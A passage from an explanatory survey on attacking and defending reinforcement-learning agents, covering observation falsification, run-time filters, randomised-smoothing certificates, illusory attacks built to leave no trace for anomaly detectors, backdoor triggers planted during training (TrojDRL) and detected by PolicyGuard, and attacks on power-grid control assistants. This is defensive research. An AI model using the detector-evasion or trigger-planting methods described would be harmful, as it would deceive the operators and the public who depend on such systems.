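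In Advis, the other policy is the agent under attack. For every recorded action, the method takes the same pessimistic probability as RADIAL, which is the lowest possible for good actions and the highest possible for bad ones, and divides it by the probability the agent actually gave that action. Averaging the returns with these ratios as weights gives an estimate of the return under attack, and training either raises this estimate or brings it closer to the ordinary return. Because the weights multiply from step to step, the estimate includes damage that builds up over time, unlike RADIAL's. Advis needs no attacker, second network or extra runs.

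A product of hundreds of ratios tends to be either close to zero or enormous, so Andam and colleagues work with short stretches of each run, use more stable versions of the estimate, and raise ε gradually during training. Even without this problem, the estimate would be approximate, because the false reading that makes one action least likely may differ from the one that makes another most likely. A real attacker may therefore be unable to produce all the pessimistic probabilities at once.

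Andam and colleagues' test was much harsher than earlier ones. A learned adversary has its own training settings, such as how fast it learns, and these strongly affect how dangerous it becomes. The team trained 432 versions of PA-AD against each of six defences and compared the strongest 5% for each. These hardly overlapped, so testing with an attacker tuned on one defence reveals little about another. The team then ran 2,328 learned attackers against every agent, where earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200.

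Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots in the test, but its ordinary performance suffered. On HalfCheetah, it scored 4,781 without an attack and 4,111 in the worst case, just ahead of RADIAL's worst case of 4,028. WocaR had the best HalfCheetah return without an attack, 5,666, and the worst under attack, −89. On Walker2d, Advis scored 2,155 in the worst case, while SA-PPO fell from 6,129 without an attack to 401 and WocaR from 6,403 to 185. Without an attack, Advis scored well below both of them on Walker2d, and on Hopper it scored only 2,600, when every other defence was above 3,100.

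These numbers differ a lot from those of Li and colleagues, whose attacks left WocaR with a return of 2,270 on HalfCheetah. The attacks are only part of the reason. Andam and colleagues also reimplemented all the methods, used a newer version of the simulator, and didn't add the SA-PPO penalty to other methods as earlier studies had done. SA-PPO's own results show how much such choices matter. Its worst-case return on Walker2d was 2,908 in the 2021 study, 997 in the comparison by Li and colleagues and 401 here, which looks like the effect of better attacks. But on HalfCheetah the same three sources give 3,028, 1,443 and 3,796, and better attacks don't seem to explain why the newest figure is the highest. A ranking of these defences from a single study is therefore weak evidence, and BARPO has not yet been tested against the larger set of attackers.

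Even within one study, the ranking of defences can depend on the share of attackers included in the average. On Walker2d, Andam and colleagues found that Advis did better than SA-PPO against the most dangerous 2% of attackers, but SA-PPO did better when they averaged over a larger share, up to the most dangerous 10%.

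## Filtering and detecting falsified observations at run time

A company that buys a finished lane-keeping system usually can't retrain it, but it can put a filter between the sensors and the policy to correct suspicious readings or raise an alarm. Because the policy stays the same, the agent in principle keeps its ordinary performance, which training-time methods often reduce. In practice, filters also alter genuine readings, and an attacker who knows which filter is in place can plan around it.

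### How the common filters work

An averaging filter gives the policy the mean of the last few observations. If a descending spacecraft's height on three successive steps is 1.00, 0.98 and 0.96, the policy receives 0.98. If an attacker falsifies only one of the three readings, the filter removes two-thirds of the error. But the average describes where the craft was one step ago, and the filter does not protect against an attacker who shifts all three readings by the same amount.

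A median filter instead passes on the middle value in order of size. From 1.00, 0.98, 0.50, 0.94 and 0.92, it picks 0.94, so the false reading of 0.50 hardly matters. An attacker has to falsify three of the five readings to control the result. The delay is longer, about two steps.

Adding a small random number to each reading can disrupt a gradient attack, which relies on a precise combination of small changes. This works only if the noise is about as large as those changes. Another filter, called feature squeezing, rounds each reading to one of a few levels, which often removes a small change. But if the reading is near the border between two levels, a tiny change can push it across, and rounding then makes the change bigger.

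Outlier clipping limits how far a reading can be from the median of recent ones. For recent readings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3 and the typical distance from it (the median of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2) is 1. If the filter allows four times the typical distance, it changes a reading of 20 to 7. A detector instead discards a suspicious observation and gives the policy the last one that looked clean. Both methods assume that genuine readings change gradually. After a real but sudden change, the agent acts on outdated information, and the next genuine reading may look even more suspicious.

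### The RoAd-RL benchmark

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön compared these filters in *RoAd-RL* (June 2026). They trained six agents with three learning algorithms on two simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft (8 readings) and driving on a highway (25 readings). They tested each agent with no attack and with each of three attacks: FGSM, PGD, and JSMA, which changes only the two most influential readings at each iteration. They repeated these tests with no filter and with each of seven filters, giving 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 combinations. Each combination ran for 600 episodes, spread over five attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, for a total of 115,200 episodes.

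The score is the agent's return averaged over the budgets, divided by its return with neither attack nor filter. A score of 1 means normal performance, and a negative score means the total return was below zero. The table shows four cases. DQN agents choose from a short list of actions, while soft actor-critic (SAC) agents choose amounts, such as how far to turn the wheel.

| Agent and attack | No filter | Average of 3 | Median of 5 | Noise | Rounding | Outlier clipping | Detector |
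|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Highway, DQN, PGD | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Averaging helped the SAC lander a lot but barely helped the DQN lander. Outlier clipping and the detector harmed both landers far more than any attack did. The attacks had no measurable effect on the SAC highway driver, but averaging nearly halved its score, and the detector cut it to about 0.16 on average across the three attacks. Averaging's effect on the highway driver doesn't fit the summary by Mohan and colleagues, which says that averaging over time performs well consistently.

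They blame distorted observations in general and don't isolate the causes. Delay is a plausible cause for the highway driver, since a car that steers by an average of old positions corrects too late. Rounding may also be a cause. The filter used 16 levels, which are about 0.13 apart for a reading between −1 and 1, so rounding can shift the reading by up to 0.067, more than the largest attack in the test.

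The other two agents, trained with PPO, are less informative. The PPO lander performed so poorly to begin with that small disturbances often raised its score. The PPO highway driver scored exactly 1.000 in every listed combination, even with the detector on. Its actions may hardly depend on its observations, in which case neither an attack nor a filter could make much difference.

The attacks apparently didn't account for the filters. In RoAd-RL's code, the attack function receives the observation and the policy but not the defence, and the code applies the filter afterwards. So the gains in the table show how well filters work against an attacker who targets the policy alone. An adaptive attacker could probably undo much of the gain from averaging, because averaging is a simple linear formula that is easy to include in the gradient calculation. The losses don't depend on what the attacker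 knows. For example, adding the detector to the highway driver worsens its performance on every trip, with or without an attack.

### Detecting and then denoising

A filter does less damage if it acts only when an observation looks wrong, and then estimates the true observation instead of reusing an old one. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) built such a defence for the simulated walking robots of the previous section.

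It uses two autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. Both carry information from earlier steps. The first, the detector, learns to rebuild normal sequences of sensor readings. It rebuilds a sequence badly when the sequence contains something unfamiliar, so it raises an alarm if any rebuilt reading differs from the original by more than a threshold. The second, the denoiser, replaces the observation with its estimate of the true one only when the detector raises an alarm.

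The team trained the denoiser on pairs of true and falsified readings. They recorded normal runs and computed attacks on the recordings afterwards, so no robot had to fall during training. They used two attacks, similar to the MAD and robust Sarsa attacks in the previous section. For the tests, they added a learned adversary and a planner that works out a harmful series of actions, then falsifies the readings to make the agent take them.

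The defence worked well against attackers who didn't know about it, even for the two attacks absent from its training. A HalfCheetah that scored 1,017 under the learned adversary scored 8,174 with the defence. The weakest result was for an Ant, whose score rose from −157 to only 1,042. Without an attack, the defended robots kept between 91% and 100% of their normal return.

Xiong and colleagues also compare their defence's worst-case returns with those of ATLA, which trains an agent against a learned adversary. Their defence had higher returns in five of ten cases. But four of those five used agents trained with TD3 rather than PPO, the learning algorithm ATLA used, and several of these agents had higher returns to begin with. Among agents trained with PPO, the defence did better only on Hopper.

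They then tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker treated the denoiser and the policy as a single network and also tried to keep the detector's rebuilding error low to avoid setting off an alarm. In the worst case, an Ant's return fell by 28%, from 3,516 to about 2,500. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the attacks were far from the best possible. In 23 of the 40 tests, the robot did better against the adaptive attack than against the unaware one, in one case by 63%. An attacker who knows about the defence can always repeat the unaware attack, so the best adaptive attack can't be weaker.

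Xiong and colleagues explain that the attacker has to fool two networks at once, and that both contain randomness. Both make a simple gradient search harder, but attackers can often average out randomness by computing the gradient many times. Outside researchers have broken many defences that passed their designers' own adaptive tests, so the 28% drop is better read as a minimum than as the worst case.

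### Guarantees from added noise

A *certificate* avoids this problem because it is a proven lower limit on performance that holds for every attack within a budget. The main way to get one is *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to the observation. The noise hides small differences, so an agent that performs well despite it can't be very sensitive to a much smaller falsification.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a guarantee for whole runs. At each step, the agent adds fresh noise to every reading, drawn from a bell curve with a spread of σ. The attacker has one budget B for the whole run. To work out how much of it an attack uses, square every change to every reading at every step, add up the squares and take the square root. If the smoothed agent succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks, then under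 any attack within the budget

probability of success ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Suppose the agent wins 95% of games with noise of σ = 0.2. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.64. For an attacker with a budget of 0.2, B/σ is 1, and the guarantee is Φ(0.64), or 74%. With a budget of 0.4, it is only 36%.

The proof was difficult because the attacker can react during the run, watching how the noise has affected the agent so far and saving its budget for a critical moment. Kumar and colleagues showed that the guarantee against any such strategy is at least as strong as the guarantee against an attacker that spends its whole budget on the first reading. They also constructed a case in which the formula is exact, so nobody can improve it without assuming something about the task.

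For tasks with more than two outcomes, the same formula applies to the chance of reaching each score, and combining the results gives a limit on the average return. The team played 10,000 episodes per setting to estimate these chances, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence. They tested two classic control tasks and two Atari games. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in a one-point version of Pong, the guaranteed performance of smoothed agents under any attack was better than the measured performance of ordinary agents under one particular attack.

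The certificates got weaker as games got longer, and a full game of Pong was too long. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by 1/255 of the brightness range takes a budget B of 84/255, or about 0.33. Doing it for 100 frames, roughly one point of Pong, takes ten times as much, or 3.3. To keep B/σ at 1, the noise would need a spread of more than three times the whole range from black to white, which would make the ball impossible to find. The proofs for Pong in the previous section cover changes of this size at every step, but only by showing that no individual action changes.

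Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, give the attacker a budget ε at every step, as the tests on walking robots do, though here ε limits the combined size of the changes to all readings. Their method is for agents that estimate the value of each available action and pick the highest. It averages these estimates over many noisy copies of the observation and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action then has value q₁ and the second best q₂, no change smaller than

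r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can make the agent choose differently. With σ at 0.1 and values of 0.8 and 0.5, r is about 0.042. More noise increases the first factor but tends to bring the two values closer together, so there is a best amount of noise for each task.

When ε is larger than r at some step, the action may change, so the method has to follow each possible action. It builds a tree of all the runs an attacker could cause and takes the lowest return among them. This is the tightest of Wu and colleagues' guarantees on the return, but the tree can become enormous, and the guarantee holds only if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

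A version that takes less compute treats the whole run at once. If a run has 100 steps, ε is 0.01 and σ is 0.1, the smoothed agent's median return under attack is at least the return it exceeds in 84% of unattacked runs. As with policy smoothing, the guarantee weakens with the square root of the number of steps.

Wu and colleagues computed certificates for agents trained with nine different methods. On Freeway, a road-crossing game, RADIAL did best, and more noise helped agents with robust training but barely helped the others. On Pong, the tree search gave a useful guarantee only for small attacks and little noise. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise reports that more noise makes a policy more robust until it starts to lower the reward. It also describes CROP's guarantees as covering only attackers that don't react during the run, unlike the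 guarantees of Kumar and colleagues.

A certificate holds only for changes within the budget, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who replaces the whole image. It assumes that the attacker can't predict the next noise sample, and that the real environment behaves like the one in which the designer estimated the agent's chances of success. It guarantees a share of what the agent achieves with noise added, and the agent may achieve much less with noise than without it.

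### Illusory attacks

Certificates don't cover large falsifications, but these should be easier to detect. For example, if a car appears to jump two metres sideways between frames, the observed motion breaks the laws of physics. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) showed in *Illusory Attacks* that a capable attacker can avoid such signs and, in the extreme case, leave no statistical trace.

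The smallest example has two possible situations and one decision. Situation A occurs a third of the time and situation B two-thirds. For simplicity, suppose the agent earns 1 if its action fits the situation and 0 otherwise. Without an attack, it observes the situation correctly, so it always earns 1.

An ordinary attacker shows the agent B whenever the truth is A, and A whenever the truth is B. The agent is always wrong and earns 0. But after 30 rounds it has seen A about 20 times instead of the expected 10, so it can detect the attack by counting.

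A more careful attacker always shows B when the truth is A, but shows A only half the time when the truth is B. The agent then sees A in half of two-thirds of the rounds, which is one-third, the same as without an attack. It is right only when the truth is B and the attacker doesn't change the observation, so its average reward is 1/3. Neither counting nor any other calculation on the observations can reveal the attack, because the observations have exactly the same probabilities as normal ones.

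An agent that expected this attack could still limit the damage by ignoring its observations and always acting as if the situation were B. It would then earn 2/3 whatever the attacker showed it, but it would give up a third of its return in every round without an attack.

In a task with many steps, the false observations must also follow from one another. The attacker replaces the first observation with a different but equally likely one. It then watches what the agent does, calculates how the world would have responded if the false observation had been true, and uses the result as the next false observation. By repeating this at each step, the attacker shows the agent a consistent world that responds properly to its actions, while its real surroundings change differently.

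Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack a *perfect illusory attack* if attacked sequences of observations and actions have the same probabilities as normal ones. A detector raises an alarm for certain sequences, so it will raise alarms equally often with or without such an attack. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 3% therefore catches 3% of perfect illusory attacks, and improving the detector or collecting more data doesn't change this.

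This requires the attacker to control every observation from the first step, see the agent's actions, and have an accurate simulator of the environment. The agent must also have no other source of information. If it has a second sensor that the attacker doesn't control, or finds out what reward it is getting, it can notice that this information contradicts the falsified observations. These conditions are easy to meet for a simulated pendulum, but on a public road the attacker would have to simulate every other driver convincingly.

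In a weaker version, the observations may deviate from normal statistics by a limited amount. The attacker network learns by trial and error to reduce the agent's return. It is penalised for implausible observations, and the penalty grows whenever the deviation exceeds the limit. This version also has an attack budget.

The team tested both versions on agents with a recent anomaly detector, set to raise false alarms in about 3% of normal runs. Each table cell gives the return, then the share of runs with an alarm. Pendulum returns are always negative. The HalfCheetah and Hopper returns aren't comparable with those in the previous section because the runs were shorter.

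| Task | No attack | Learned adversary | Limited illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 / 3% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 4% | −1,205 / 3% |
| CartPole | 500 / 3% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 4% | 30 / 3% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 3% |
| Hopper | 958 / 3% | −762 / 96% | −261 / 2% | 679 / 3% |

The learned adversary did the most damage in every task, but the detector nearly always caught it. The limited illusory attack did almost as much harm on CartPole and somewhat less on the other tasks, and it rarely set off the detector. The perfect attack was weak on Hopper, perhaps because the team started the false run from the mirror image of the true starting position instead of searching for the most harmful false start.

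Only the perfect attack is undetectable in principle. The limited attack never set off the detector on HalfCheetah, although normal runs set it off 3% of the time. The attack's false readings may therefore have been more regular than real ones, and a detector that also flagged unusually regular readings might catch it.

Ten graduate students also watched a video of Pendulum and CartPole each working normally, then judged whether the system in each of a series of short clips was the same. They thought something was wrong in 81% of clips with the learned adversary, 32% of clips with the limited illusory attack, and 34% of clips with no attack. So they couldn't tell the illusory attack from normal operation. The study was very small, the CartPole clips lasted only ten frames, and judging a clip is a different task from noticing that one's own assistant is misbehaving, which a later section covers.

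Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences may not be enough, and that designers should also protect the sensors and their connection to the agent. An alarm is useful only if the agent can respond to it safely. A car can perhaps slow down and hand control to the driver, but a robot in mid-stride has fewer options.

### Triggers planted during training

An attacker with access to the training process doesn't need to falsify much at run time. *TrojDRL* (2019) describes the first attack of this kind on reinforcement-learning agents. The attacker stamps a small pattern, the trigger, on a tiny fraction of the training observations and changes their rewards. For example, to make the agent move left when it sees the trigger, the attacker assigns a high reward to moving left on the stamped observations. The agent learns its normal task from the other observations, and it passes ordinary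 tests because they don't contain the trigger.

The attack works even if the attacker can change only what the environment sends to the agent, and not the agent's actions. This is a realistic danger for anyone who pays another company to train an agent. The trigger can also be something the environment itself produces rather than an artificial mark, as in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021), so nobody has to tamper with the observations on their way to the agent. In a two-player game, for example, the trigger can be a particular series of moves by the opponent. A filter that looks for falsified observations can't detect such a trigger, because the observations are true.

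*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) looks for the strange behaviour that a trigger causes instead of the trigger itself. It first runs the suspect agent for 20,000 episodes in an environment known to be clean, then fits a Gaussian process to the records. This statistical model predicts the final reward of a run and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. PolicyGuard uses only the uncertainty, which is high when the agent does something unlike anything in the records.

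In a simplified case with one recorded example and no measurement noise, the uncertainty about a new observation at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²), where d is in units learned from the data. The uncertainty is 0 for an exact repeat, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. With thousands of records, it is low near any of them and high elsewhere.

The model needs a complete run to make a prediction, but a useful alarm has to come before the run ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the agent's run so far to the endings of recorded runs to make a set of artificial complete runs. It calculates the uncertainty at the current step for each, drops the highest and lowest quarters of the values, and averages the rest. The method uses only observations and actions, so it also works on an agent whose network the buyer can't inspect.

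Guo and Huang measured how well PolicyGuard's uncertainty scores separate triggered steps from normal ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a random triggered step scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 on three Atari games with a small image patch as the trigger, and 0.859 on four two-player games with the opponent's moves as the trigger. STRIP, an older detector, scored higher on the image patches, at 0.900, but it requires access to the probability the agent gives to each action.

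The tests also included a cruder trap, in which the attacker adds a second, harmful policy and a line of code that switches to it when the trigger appears, instead of training the agent to misbehave. STRIP and several other detectors dropped to about 0.5, while PolicyGuard reached 0.868 on image patches and 0.878 on opponents' moves. SHINE was the only other method that still performed well, scoring 0.826 and 0.810, but it has to wait until the end of the run.

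PolicyGuard is set up without examples of triggers, so all the triggers in these tests are new to it. It also worked against a more recent attack, Q-Inception from 2025, scoring 0.843 on Pong and 0.864 on Breakout. At the chosen alarm threshold, it caught 75% and 80% of triggered steps and raised false alarms on about 10% of normal ones, or about 20 in a run of 200 normal steps. An operator could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, since the compromised agents usually needed at least seven bad steps to lose an Atari game. This would help less if false alarms also cluster.

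In an adaptive test, the attacker used PolicyGuard's own model to choose harmful actions that looked normal. On two games, the agent didn't learn the trap until the attacker had corrupted more than 40% of the training data, twice the usual share. Above that level, the trap worked, but the agent played noticeably worse without the trigger and the uncertainty rose again. This is good evidence that PolicyGuard works against this one strategy, though another attacker might find a better compromise.

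Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps get higher uncertainty on average, but only by assuming that triggered behaviour lies further from the recorded behaviour than normal behaviour does. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that suddenly falls over, but less so for a car that takes the wrong exit if the records contain many cars taking that exit for good reasons. PolicyGuard also depends on a clean environment, which may be hard to provide if the trigger occurs naturally. The trigger might then appear during the 20,000 recorded episodes, and the model would learn to treat the harmful behaviour as normal.

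## Power-grid control assistants and interference with actions

An agent can read its surroundings correctly and choose a good action, but still fail because an attacker changes the action before it takes effect or damages equipment the agent relies on. Both attacks are a concern in a power grid, where an assistant proposes an action, an operator decides whether to take it, and equipment many kilometres away carries it out.

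Current heats a power line, so each line has a limit on how much it can carry. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual rules in Grid2Op, a simulator researchers use to develop control-room assistants. A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects automatically. Its power then takes other routes, which may overload more lines, and this cascade can end in a blackout. To prevent this, the agent can cheaply reroute power by switching lines on or off or rearranging the connections inside a substation. It can also change how much each power station produces, called redispatching, but this is expensive. At each five-minute step, the agent sees the flow on every line and can simulate an action before choosing it.

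In most of this research the agent acts alone, but in a control room it would only advise. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that suggests switching actions and shows their likely effects in under three seconds. The operator then confirms one action. One tool, GridOptions, is already used in a control room. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the grid operator TenneT introduced it, and its use showed that even simple switching plans could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. GridOptions searches for plans with an optimisation method and is not one of the trained agents that researchers have attacked.

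### Replacing or blending the action

The two standard models of action attack come from Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. In both, the agent chooses an action a, the adversary chooses an action ā, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's power. In the replacement model, ā takes effect with probability α, and otherwise a does. In the blending model, the action that takes effect is always

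(1 − α)a + αā

Suppose an assistant orders a power station to cut its output by 20 megawatts, the adversary wants an increase of 30, and α is 0.1. Under replacement, the station usually cuts output by 20 megawatts, but one time in ten it raises output by 30. Under blending, it cuts output by 15 every time. Blending does not work for a switch that can only be open or closed. For robots, Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden push, and blending to a constant force or a change in the robot's weight.

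Preparing for the worst adversary can change which plan is best. Suppose that α is 0.1 in the replacement model and that a short route runs beside a drop for three steps. The agent gets a reward of 10 for completing the route, but if the adversary overrides any step, the agent falls and gets −100. The chance of three steps without an override is 0.9³, or 0.729, so the expected reward is 0.729 × 10 − 0.271 × 100, or about −19.8. A safe route that gives 6 whatever the adversary does is better whenever α is above about 1.2%. If no attack ever comes, however, the cautious agent earns 4 points less on every trip than it would on the short route. A grid operator faces a similar choice between a cheap layout that one wrong switch could overload and a more expensive one with spare capacity.

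Tessler and colleagues prove that the replacement model, unlike the observation attacks on the three-state ring, always has a best policy that is not random. Only one action, the agent's or the adversary's, takes effect at each step, so the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable. Under blending, both take effect at once, and the agent may need to choose at random. For example, let actions range from −1 to 1, let α be 0.5, and let the reward be the absolute value of the blended action. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is 0. If the agent flips a coin between 1 and −1, and the adversary can't see the result in advance, the average reward is 0.5 whatever the adversary does.

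They trained a policy network and an adversary network together, with α at 0.1, on the simulated robots described earlier. They then changed the robots' mass or replaced some of their actions with random ones. In most tasks, both kinds of training beat ordinary training, even without any disturbance. But the replacement-trained agent did worse at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for it to learn the task. The approach needs only a value for α, not a list of possible disturbances, but they acknowledge that it can't cover every worst case.

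Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, tested these agents against stronger attacks. Their adversary may add a disturbance δ of up to ε to each motor command. Their defence doesn't train an adversary. Like WocaR, it learns a worst-case value Q, here with the target

r + γ · min over permitted δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ)

where a′ is the action the agent chooses next. This is easier to compute than WocaR's version, because there is no need to work out which actions a false reading could cause. The policy then learns from a mixture of ordinary and worst-case values. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then under the strongest attack, which picks the disturbance with the lowest worst-case value at each step.

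| Robot | No defence | Replacement or blending (better of the two) | Worst-case values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

With the older training, Ant and HalfCheetah performed far worse than with no defence, whether or not they were attacked, so the better ordinary performance reported in 2019 doesn't hold in general. Worst-case values gave the best results on every robot, but the strongest attack still reduced the return by 54% to 75%. On HalfCheetah, the advantage of worst-case values over no defence under that attack was smaller than the margin of error.

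An attacker may also remove options before the agent chooses, for example by disabling a remote-controlled switch. In a small poker game with two actions, Kujur (2026), *When Actions Disappear*, compared removing options with replacing the chosen action. The player's average result was −0.02 per hand without an attack, −0.24 with learned replacement and −1.01 with learned removal. An attacker free to replace any action could force the same play as one who removes options, so the difference probably reflects how the replacement attacker was limited or trained. In a larger poker game, one form of training with randomly missing actions reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.82, but another didn't help. Kujur concludes that designers should protect the few decisions where losing an option does the most harm. For a grid, that might mean providing a second way to relieve the most critical lines.

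### Training against an adversary that disturbs the surroundings

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) let an adversary push the robot's body, for example by applying a force to Hopper's foot. The agent's commands still take effect as sent, so this is interference with the surroundings rather than with actions. The method, usually called RARL, trains the agent and the adversary in turns, as ATLA later did with an adversary that falsifies sensor readings.

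Pinto and colleagues mainly wanted robots that still work when reality differs from the simulator, rather than security. They treat such differences as extra forces. A rougher floor, for instance, acts like a force against the direction of movement. They trained 50 agents per task, and those trained with RARL coped better with a learned adversary and with changes in mass and friction that they had not met in training. This is some evidence that training against one kind of interference can help with another, though the two are physically similar.

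The adversary learned some subtle attacks. When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further or drop the pole. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down. Pinto and colleagues also warn that an agent may overfit to an adversary that never changes, and that an adversary with too much force stops the agent from learning at all.

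### Opponents that cut power lines

Grid operators have long followed the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single line or power station. Checking every possible loss for every hour ahead takes too much computing time in a large grid. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, therefore proposed training agents against an opponent that disconnects lines. The opponent changes the grid itself, while the agent's readings stay accurate and its commands still work.

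The opponent can cut one line a day for four hours, chosen from a list of ten. It picks the time at random and favours lines carrying more than their usual load. It doesn't learn, and it is deliberately random so that agents can't prepare for its habits. Grid benchmarks still include opponents, including the 118-substation benchmark in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026).

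They used this opponent in one of two competitions in 2020 and then ran the leading agents from both with and without it. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and one that completes every scenario scores 80. Three agents from the competition with the opponent scored 71, 64 and 74 when tested without it, and 61, 52 and 45 when tested with it. A strong agent from the other competition dropped from 58 to 19. Training against an opponent appears to help a lot, though Omnes and colleagues point out that they had only one strong agent for comparison. Different teams also built the agents, which may explain part of the difference.

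They then measured how often the grid could have survived the loss of a line before the agent could respond. One of the three agents trained with the opponent did clearly better than all the others. The other two did no better than a simple program that only reconnects lines, so their good scores probably came from repairing damage quickly. Quick repairs help little if the first cut causes a blackout before the agent can act.

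*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) replaced the random opponent with a learned adversary. It sees the whole state of the grid and can cut a line every 50 steps (about four hours). It can attack about a sixth of the lines, not counting those whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. One attack was usually enough to black out the grid. An adversary trained on one agent also did serious damage to others, so keeping an agent's code secret is weak protection. The attacks apparently transferred because the adversary had learned which lines matter most.

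For the defence, they trained an agent for 100 rounds without an adversary, then for another 100 against the learned adversary, which stayed fixed. Training an untrained agent against the adversary worked badly. They did not alternate between training the agent and the adversary, as RARL does, because earlier work had found that this was slow and did not make agents more robust. The table gives the score and the number of steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864 (three days).

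| Opponent in training | No attack | Random cuts | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 / 738 | −72 / 65 | −77 / 46 |
| Random cuts | 42 / 746 | −60 / 102 | −86 / 24 |
| Learned adversary | 56 / 864 | −24 / 308 | −39 / 333 |

Against the learned adversary, the defended agent kept the grid running for about 28 hours instead of four. It also did better when it wasn't under attack, whereas the robots trained against the strongest observation attacks did worse. Training on random cuts gave no protection against chosen ones. But even the best agent's score under attack was far below 0, the score for doing nothing on an undisturbed grid. The test also appears to have used the same fixed adversary as the training, and Pan and colleagues don't report retraining that adversary against the defended agent. Testing against a retrained adversary would show whether the agent had overfitted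 in the way Pinto and colleagues warn about.

### Robustness and resilience

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, measure robustness and resilience separately. Robustness is the ability to keep performing well under disturbance, and resilience is the ability to adapt and recover after performance has dropped. A grid assistant that performs badly for an hour, for example, may or may not recover afterwards. An agent can have one property without the other, such as when it rarely makes a mistake but can't recover from the ones it makes.

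One study tested a pre-trained agent on a small 14-bus grid, in 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps (four weeks). The adversaries changed only the readings the agent received, never its actions or the grid. The study left out attacks on the agent's actions because the systems that carry out switching commands have strong security and attackers rarely know the grid's layout.

The random adversary imitates faulty equipment. At each step, it starts a new fault with a set probability, which sets one reading to zero or multiplies it by a random factor, for half an hour on average. The gradient adversary changes every reading at every step by up to 10%, a limit taken from an earlier study, which reported that the grid's own consistency checks miss changes of that size. It doesn't need access to the agent's network, because it estimates the gradient by changing each reading slightly and observing how the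 agent's preferences shift. The learned adversary chooses when to attack. It can use changes of up to 10% to push the agent towards a particular action, or set as many as three readings to zero or a huge number.

When each step had a 20% chance of a new random fault, the agent kept the grid running about 95% as long as it did without faults. It also coped well with the gradient adversary. Under the learned adversary, all three main robustness measures (total reward, survival time and reward per action) fell below 30% of normal. The table shows how much each adversary changed the agent's actions (a similarity of 1 means no change) and how long the grid's state took to recover after a disturbance.

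| Adversary | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity to the original action | Recovery time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% | 6.1 | 0.005 | 331 |
| Random faults, 100% | 33.7 | 0.004 | 304 |
| Gradient | 1.7 | 0.240 | 452 |
| Learned | 53.4 | 0.025 | 1,057 |

The learned adversary changed about one action in 19, but recovery took nearly four days, compared with just over one day for random faults at 20%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the learned adversary could make much larger changes than the gradient one. The study covers a single agent and doesn't test a defence.

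Resilience figures can be misleading when survival is low. The learned adversary caused the fewest drops in reward per 1,000 steps, 0.38 versus 0.64 for random faults at 20%, probably because many runs ended in a blackout before there was anything to recover from. Average reward can also be a misleading measure of safety. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), FGSM reduced an agent's mean reward more than PGD did, but PGD caused substantially more voltage violations.

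### What an approving operator would catch

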